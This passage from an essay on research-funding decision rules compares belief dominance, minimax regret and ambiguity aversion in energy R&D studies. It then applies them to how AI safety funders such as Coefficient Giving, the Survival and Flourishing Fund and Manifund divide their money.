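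The budget depended even on how the researchers averaged the teams' estimates. Equal weighting keeps each team's estimates together and averages the resulting costs. The researchers also tried averaging the estimates for each technology separately, which allows for a future where UMass is right about nuclear power and Harvard is right about solar. In the slides for Baker (2018), *Robust Energy Technology Policy*, that method gives a budget of 234, with 76 percent for nuclear power. One method's budget is four times the other's, although both treat the teams equally and maximise expected value.

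The two studies also disagree about whether a cautious rule spends less on research. The worst-case rule tended to spend least in the 2015 study, but in the 2020 study it spent four times as much as equal weighting. With Harvard's estimates, carbon capture went from low funding in every 2015 portfolio to 70 percent of the budget in 2020. The 2015 study discounted future costs at 5 percent a year and counted climate damage, while the 2020 study discounted at 3 percent and left damage out. The lower rate may be the main reason for the change, because it gives more weight to savings late in the century and so favours expensive research. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, calls the worst-case method often too conservative, but in research funding a conservative rule can lead to either a small budget or a very large one.

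The best budget also changed unevenly under rules between the extremes. As the dislike of ambiguity grew, the best budget under the smooth rule of Klibanoff and colleagues went from 59 to 75, 78, 398 and then 239.

### Dropping portfolios that every team rejects

Baker, Bosetti and Salo designed their method, *belief dominance*, to help people who cannot agree on a rule. The analyst calculates each portfolio's expected cost using each team's estimates. One portfolio dominates another if its expected cost is no higher on any team's estimates and lower on at least one. The analyst then removes every dominated portfolio. A project that appears in all the remaining portfolios is a *core* project, which the funder should back whatever else it decides. The funder should reject projects that appear in none of them and negotiate over the rest.

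For example, two portfolios differ only in nuclear research, which one funds at the middle level and the other at the high level. With middle-level funding, the expected cost is $22,671 billion on Harvard's estimates, $25,442 billion on FEEM's and $15,142 billion on UMass's. With high funding, it is $22,744 billion, $25,468 billion and $15,153 billion. The second portfolio has a higher expected cost on all three, so there is no reason to choose it, however much weight one gives each team's estimates.

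Baker, Bosetti and Salo report that 13 of the 243 portfolios survive. But three of the 13, including that second portfolio, are each beaten by another portfolio on all three teams' estimates. Baker's 2018 slides probably explain why. They include the technology-by-technology average as a fourth set of beliefs, and the three portfolios survive only because of it. Ten survive on the three teams' estimates alone.

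Either way, every surviving portfolio funds bioelectricity at the high level and nuclear research at the middle level or above. These shared commitments cost about 36 on the paper's scale, while the surviving portfolios' total budgets run from 47 to 398, so they make up most of the cheapest portfolio but less than a tenth of the most expensive. The expensive decision, whether to fund nuclear power or carbon capture at the high level, remains unresolved.

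Every rule that Baker, Bosetti and Salo considered has at least one best choice among the non-dominated portfolios, so people can discard the rest before they argue about which rule to use. Core projects also stay in the core if evidence later rules out some of the beliefs, but the core may shrink if someone adds a new belief.

Some of the surviving portfolios are compromises that none of the rules selects. Baker, Bosetti and Salo ranked the survivors under 5,150 ways of weighting the three teams. High funding for biofuels was in the top-ranked portfolio for 16 percent of the weightings, but in at least one of the top three for 79 percent. The worst-case rule's portfolio ranked among the worst three for half of the weightings.

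In the running example, the method's result depends on the returns curves. The colleague swaps the probabilities that the funder's best guess gives to A and B. With straight-line returns, the method rules out any allocation that gives money to C, because moving that money to A is better on both views. Every split between A and B survives, including giving everything to either, so neither is guaranteed any money and there is no core. With logarithmic returns, every surviving allocation gives at least 37 percent to A, 28 percent to B and 14 percent to C, so the funder and the colleague only have to agree on how to divide the remaining fifth or so of the budget.

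### Adding disagreement about climate damage

The three teams disagreed about technology, but economists also disagree about how much harm warming does. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff combined the three teams' views with three models of climate damage, DICE, FUND and PAGE, giving nine sets of beliefs. They assumed a carbon tax instead of a fixed temperature goal.

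With a tax of $125 a ton, 16 of the 243 portfolios survived. All 16 gave high funding to solar power and bioelectricity. High solar funding had joined the core since the 2020 study. Some survivors now gave nuclear research only low funding, so a funder who had treated middling nuclear funding as settled in 2020 would have had to reconsider it. High funding for bioelectricity was the only recommendation that both studies supported.

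Disagreement among the damage models and disagreement among the experts affected different technologies. For almost any weighting of the experts, the best level of nuclear funding was high under DICE and middling under PAGE and FUND. For biofuels and carbon capture, the damage models mostly agreed, and the choice depended more on which experts the funder trusted. More interviews with nuclear engineers would therefore do little to settle how much to spend on nuclear research, which depends on what warming does to the economy.

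More portfolios survived when climate policy was weaker, with 37 under a $50 tax and 56 under no policy. Emissions are higher in those cases, so the damage models' estimates differ more. Four portfolios survived under all three policies, and Kanyako and colleagues propose them as a starting point for negotiation.

### Doubt about whose estimates to trust

These studies treat each team as a single expert. *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke, 2012) instead uses the individual answers of 14 solar specialists to assess whether the European Union should keep its solar research budget, raise it by half or double it.

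Their funder starts by weighting all the experts equally, then lets the weights move away from equality, up to a chosen distance. At the greatest distance, one expert can get all the weight. For each distance, they calculated the best and worst expected payoffs and combined them according to how pessimistic the funder is. The table gives net payoffs in billions of dollars.

| Solar research budget | Equal weights | Worst case, any weights allowed | Best case, any weights allowed |
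|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| Raised by half | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

Doubling the budget was best for nearly every combination of distance and pessimism. Keeping it unchanged was best only if the funder was willing to ignore most of the experts and also feared the worst case. Raising it by half was never best. The losses in the third column are proportional to the budgets, so the worst case is apparently that the research achieves nothing.

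The experts' cost estimates were closer together with a doubled budget than with the current one, but uncertainty about which expert to trust mattered more with the doubled budget. The benefit of solar power rises steeply once its cost falls below about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the larger budget makes such costs more likely. Small differences between experts around that threshold therefore produce large differences in payoff. A funder who looked only at the spread of the estimates would have wrongly concluded that the choice of expert mattered less with the larger budget.

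### Minimax regret across a hundred climate models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) used many more possible worlds. It concerned how fast to cut emissions, not how to divide research money, but it shows how minimax regret behaves when some mistakes are far worse than others. Rennels and colleagues built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They worked out the best policy for each model and then tested every policy in all 100.

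The minimax-regret policy, which had the smallest maximum regret, ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised average welfare, treating every model as equally likely, did so nearly thirty years later. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never passed 2.6°C. Across all the policies and models, peak warming reached as much as 5°C.

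The main reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little. The largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came mostly from the one damage estimate in which warming slows economic growth permanently. As with Britain's electricity supply, a few extreme scenarios determined the answer, although 80 of the 100 models used other damage estimates.

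Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the change of rule, but part of the thirty-year gap may have another cause. They also tried minimising *average* regret, and that policy reached zero emissions in 2050 too. Minimising average regret over equally likely models should give the same policy as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable result in each model does not depend on the policy chosen, yet the two policies differed by decades. The researchers had to choose the average-regret policy from the list of 100 but searched for the average-welfare policy without that limit, so the list or the numerical search may explain much of the gap. The two regret rules, which used the same list, gave nearly identical policies until 2050.

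Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that their policies never change as evidence arrives and that they had few models of what cutting emissions costs. They also assume that one of the 100 models is right. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) criticizes earlier minimax-regret studies of climate policy for a similar assumption, that one of six climate models was correct. It proposes letting models count as possible to different degrees and adding a residual state for whatever nobody has described. A funder who added such a state would still need to specify what each option achieves there before calculating regret.

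### What a safety funder could copy

Baker, Bosetti and Diaz Anadon describe three parts of an energy research decision: expert estimates of what research would achieve at different funding levels, economic models that estimate how much those achievements would benefit society, and a decision rule. A funder of AI safety research has many decision rules to choose from but lacks most of the estimates and models.

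The surveys described earlier asked AI researchers how likely each kind of catastrophe was, or whether each threat should get more resources. The energy teams asked what a technology would cost if governments funded it at a given level. Safety funders could similarly ask specialists how likely it is that, within three years, a monitoring method will be able to catch 99 percent of planted sabotage at today's budget, at twice that and at ten times that. Those answers could later be checked against results, unlike most estimates of the chance of extinction.

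A safety funder comparing two expert surveys could easily mistake a difference in method for a disagreement about the threat. Baker, Bosetti and Diaz Anadon report that differences in how studies question experts can matter as much as differences between experts within a study. For solar power, in-person interviews were associated with lower cost estimates, and European experts were more optimistic than American ones.

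The economic model would be much harder to replace. GCAM can estimate how much a cheaper reactor saves, but no comparable record links a better monitoring method to a lower risk of catastrophe. The energy results show why such a model matters. FEEM's experts expected research to improve bioelectricity less than any other technology they assessed, so a funder who looked only at likely progress would have ranked it last. Yet every surviving portfolio in 2020 gave it high funding.

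Belief dominance needs fewer inputs, but it works best when views are not too far apart. Each of the five threats in the survey by Clarke and colleagues had at least one respondent who thought it by far the most likely. If research on the five threats had similar payoffs and linear returns, giving all the money to any one of them would be best on some respondent's view, so the method would not rule out any threat or place any in the core. It would help more with choosing among projects on a single threat, or when returns diminish enough that everyone has reason to fund several threats.

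The energy studies also never included zero as a funding level, so no rule could drop a technology altogether. Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2016) argue in *Too Early to Pick Winners* that disagreement among experts is a reason to diversify research, but studies without a zero level cannot fully test that argument. A safety funder that copied the method should add a zero level for every threat.

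Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis also found that research funding affected which climate target was best. In their model, the government chose its target after seeing which technologies had succeeded. When climate damage was high, the strictest target was the best choice 5 percent of the time with low research funding for everything and 43 percent of the time with high funding for everything. On the combined estimates, middling funding for biofuels became worthwhile only because it made the stricter target affordable more often. Some safety research may be valuable in the same way. For example, a reliable test for hidden goals might lower the risk little by itself but give a government grounds to halt a dangerous system. A funder would undervalue that research if its payoff table assumed that governments would act the same way whatever the results.

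## How AI safety funders divide money now

Few AI safety funders use a formula to divide their money. Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide on AI safety grants. They do not appear to calculate regrets or worst cases, but several of their habits have much the same effect as one of the rules.

### One funder with more than half the money

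Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder and mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

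The table compares it with other philanthropic funders of AI safety, in millions of dollars. All the figures are estimates from public information as of August 2026, and some are little more than guesses. For example, Longview Philanthropy's 2026 figure is twice what Longview appeared to have given by June. The table may also count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through each other.

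| Funder | 2025 | Share of 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Six smaller funders together | about 30 | 5% | about 60 | 4% |

Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 was about 70 percent, based on its own figure of $351 million. Its share of all safety spending is smaller, because the list leaves out governments and the AI companies' in-house safety teams.

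A funder this large can determine much of the field's allocation. Suppose the whole field's money is the budget in the running example and returns are logarithmic, so that the best shares for A, B and C are 58, 28 and 14 percent. If the largest funder had given everything to A in 2025, the other funders could not have brought A's share below 72 percent. In 2026 they could put their 44 percent into B and C, and the field would end up at 56, 29 and 15, close to the best split. But if the largest funder gave everything to C by mistake, the others could do no better than about 30 percent for A and 14 for B, and even that would require them to recognize the mistake and have projects ready to fund.

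Many organisations depend on Coefficient Giving. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, likens this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, many of its grantees could not find another funder able to cover most of their budget. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. The funder's views therefore influence not only which projects get money but also which ones people propose, before any rule for dividing the money is applied. Lewars, who advises donors and runs a fund, acknowledges a conflict of interest. The claim that Coefficient Giving outspends almost every other AI safety funder at least tenfold looks out of date for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, on the estimates above.

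### Large bets and hedges

Coefficient Giving concentrates its money more than it used to. It made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, including its largest ever for AI safety, $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is due more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving says it wants to "bet big from the start" where its conviction is high, which resembles maximising expected value when a project has high start-up costs.

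Even so, the Resolution grant is less than a sixth of the year's expected total. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams each cover one theme and hedge across possible arrival dates for transformative AI. A separate team plans for its arrival within a few years. The leader of this grantmaking expects most of the work to be worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer. Looking for such work resembles robust decision making, though nobody describes testing plans against thousands of possible futures.

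A shortage of staff may concentrate the money further. At the estimated 2026 total of about $1.8 billion, Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers would each direct $30 million to $60 million a year. A grantmaker with that much to give away and little time has a reason to prefer one large grant to ten small ones, whichever threat the grants address. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, which speeds up approval but leaves fewer people to challenge a best guess. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation.

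### Worldview diversification and hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving also divides its money among whole areas of charity, a practice it calls *worldview diversification*. A worldview is a set of assumptions about what matters morally and how to bring about change. *Worldview Diversification* lists four, centred on global health, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress and the welfare of animals as well as people. Work against factory farming may look far better than global health to someone who thinks animal suffering matters even slightly, and worthless to someone who thinks it doesn't matter at all. Coefficient Giving sees no neutral way to settle such disputes, so it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

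Taken literally, shares equal to credibility would give A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 percent in the running example. A funder gets the same shares by maximising the expected logarithm of the good done. Raising a payoff from 6 to 10 then adds the same amount to the score however the funder divides the money, so the best shares depend only on the probabilities. This suits worldviews, because nobody can compare their payoffs. If returns are linear, these shares have an expected value of about 3.5 points, compared with 5 for giving everything to A.

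The argument from incomparable values gives little guidance inside AI safety. All the AI work falls under the worldview concerned with global catastrophic risk, and research on different threats can be compared by its effect on the chance of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving also gives practical reasons for spreading money across areas, and these do apply within AI safety. Each area eventually runs out of excellent projects, so returns diminish. A funder that already works in several areas can also move money quickly when its beliefs change.

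The shares have changed under this practice. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It later made a one-time increase to $1 billion to prepare the charities for the much larger philanthropic funding it expects for such work.

*Hits-based giving* means funding many projects that will probably fail in order to find a few very large successes. *Our grantmaking process*, by ARM Fund, another funder of work on AI risk, compares the approach to a venture capital firm's. In effect, the funder maximises expected value without caution. Suppose one grant has a 5 percent chance of removing 2 points of risk and another is certain to remove 0.05. The funder would choose the first, which removes 0.1 points in expectation, although maximin would choose the second.

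Twenty independent grants of the first kind have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success. But this approach is the most exposed to the optimizer's curse, because it relies on estimates of large payoffs from projects with little track record.

### Evaluators with their own curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the most formal procedure of these funders. It organises grants, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and calls its method the *S-process*, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn and assigns some money on behalf of each, following that evaluator's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder can simulate how the grants would change if it delegated more money to one evaluator and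 less to another.

The funder and the colleague who swaps the probabilities of A and B could act as two evaluators, each with half the budget. Each counts what the other has already given. Returns are logarithmic, so the funder values A's next dollar at 5 divided by A's total funding, and the colleague values it at 3 divided by that total. As they take turns, the funder gives almost everything to A, while the colleague gives most of its money to B and the rest to C. A, B and C end up with 49, 39 and 12 percent of the budget. If the two had averaged their probabilities and spent the money jointly, the shares would have been 48, 38 and 14 percent.

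The difference is small, but it favors a project with one enthusiast over a project that everyone rates as fairly good, because in this example each threat ends up with money in proportion to the higher of the two estimates of its weight. That protects unusual ideas, but it also rewards whoever has overestimated the most. If returns were linear, the funder would give everything to A and the colleague everything to B, so the money would be spread across both because the evaluators disagree.

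The organisers can also influence the split through the tracks they set up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve evaluators for that year's round: six on the main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. In the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), recommendations on the freedom track exceeded an advance estimate of $1 million to $3 million.

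Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, offers similar technology to any donor. Each participant funds the best project until another dollar would do as much good at the next one. When several want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in that round. This addresses the problem that every donor would like the others to pay first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons use the most explicit method of allocation, but together they account for only about 3 percent of the estimated money for 2026.

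### Regrantors and open calls

In *regranting*, a funder gives individuals budgets to grant as they choose, without a committee. On the platform Manifund, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of only a few good opportunities. If each regrantor backs a personal favourite, the split of money roughly matches the split in their opinions. Martin Starr's domain criterion also counts the views that favour each option, but it gives all the money to the option that the most views favour.

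Manifund's best evidence is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Treating the $160 million grant like an investment in a company, Manifund calculates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting. The calculation measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, not how much the research reduced risk. When that funder supplies more than half of the field's money, a regrantor can do well on this measure by predicting what the funder will like. One success picked out afterwards is also weak evidence about the other grants, though Manifund lists several that led to widely used research tools or organisations.

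Open calls spread money across topics that the funder chooses beforehand. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) asked for technical research to prepare for AI systems that might be misaligned, under five headings: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, trust from first principles, and alternative approaches. Open Philanthropy wanted some methods for AI agents of nearly human ability and others that might still work on superintelligence. Most of these topics address the same threat model, like several agendas against threat A. Other calls cover a single theme. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer.

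### The case for uncorrelated bets

Some people think these methods still produce too little variety. One contributor to the EA Forum argued in 2026 that a field with plenty of money should worry less about funding bad projects and more about missing good ones. Funders prefer proposals that they can specify and compare in advance, so they overlook whole kinds of work without deciding against them. AI safety research also changes the situation it studies, which makes it risky to optimise on a fixed model. On this view, funders should make many small grants to approaches that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, look at the results after six to twelve months, and expand what works. They should value projects that survive in the widest range of futures, even if their typical results are worse, which is very close to robust satisficing.

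The best objection to spreading money across many uncorrelated bets is that the field is short of people, so even a small grant can use up scarce research time. In a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun 2026), Braun praised researchers whose ambitious projects had not worked out. A commenter named Buck replied that research on reading models' internal workings had probably been bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful. If researchers are now the scarce resource, spreading them thinly has the same drawback that spreading money had when money was scarce. The objection only partly succeeds, because Buck's example is an area that attracted many people at once, and an advocate of uncorrelated bets could cite it as a failure to spread.

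More independent funders also give a harmful project more chances to find a backer, a problem called the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose each of five funders has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 41 percent. If the project needs two of them to agree, the chance falls to 8 percent, slightly below the 10 percent for a single funder. Lewars similarly argues that a handful of funders who compare notes hardly act unilaterally, while a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake. If the new funders hire from the same small circle, their mistakes will not be independent, and adding them will change the risk less in either case.

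### No published split by threat

There seems to be no published breakdown of AI safety spending by threat model. Published figures divide the money by funder, recipient or type of work. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a training placement there. That is over two fifths of the $351 million for the year, but it covers research on any threat. Coefficient Giving also spent more than $150 million on biosecurity in the first part of 2026, partly in response to AI misuse and partly in response to natural pandemics and other dangers.

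Someone could make a rough breakdown of AI safety grants from Manifund's public database, *Trace*. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) does something similar for training, labelling the projects of four fellowship programmes by research theme. Sorting grants by threat would be harder, because threats overlap and lists divide them differently. Having two people sort the same grants separately would show how much this affects the results.

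Until someone does this, outsiders cannot tell whether the field is closer to spending all its money on one threat or to dividing it equally among three. Most respondents at the 2026 summit wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover, but they had no published figure for how much that work was already getting.

### When the best guess moves

How soon AI transforms the world affects which research can finish in time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By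 August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland gave a 10 percent chance to a date before June 2027 and another 10 percent to one after October 2070.

The next change came within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a harder milestone, an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their forecasts changed mainly because METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They inferred that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, even the boldest version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. A funder who used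 the model would have been tempted to drop that scenario from its table.

How much such a move matters depends on how much of the money has already been spent. Suppose slow research removes 10 points of risk if dangerous AI arrives after 2029 and none if it arrives sooner, while quick research removes 6 points if it arrives sooner and 3 if later. At a 40 percent chance of early arrival, slow research removes an expected 6 points and quick research 4.2, so a funder maximising expected value gives everything to slow research. If the chance then rises to 75 percent, the expected reductions are 2.5 points for slow research and 5.25 for quick research. A funder who has already spent everything on slow research is then 2.75 points worse off than one who waited and can fund quick research.

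An even split would have lost 0.9 points on the first estimate and halved the later loss. Spending half on slow research and holding the rest until the estimate changed would also have halved the later loss, without losing anything on the first estimate, as long as the later money did as much good. Coefficient Giving thinks it would not, because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. Multi-year grants have the opposite drawback, because they commit the money before the next revision. Researchers also change subject more slowly than funders can move money.

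A funder can also lose by following every revision. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, and progress from there to an AI that beats experts at everything may depend on data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found many sceptics even as several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. If the sceptics are right and the chance of early arrival is still 40 percent, a funder who moved everything to quick research in November gave up 1.8 points.

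The size of the budget also changes with these forecasts. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years, since many safety donors hold their wealth in AI.

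A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter, because funding is worth much less in a world where AI has stalled. That is plausible for threats from future systems, but less so for misuse of models that people can already download, because they could still misuse them after share prices fell.
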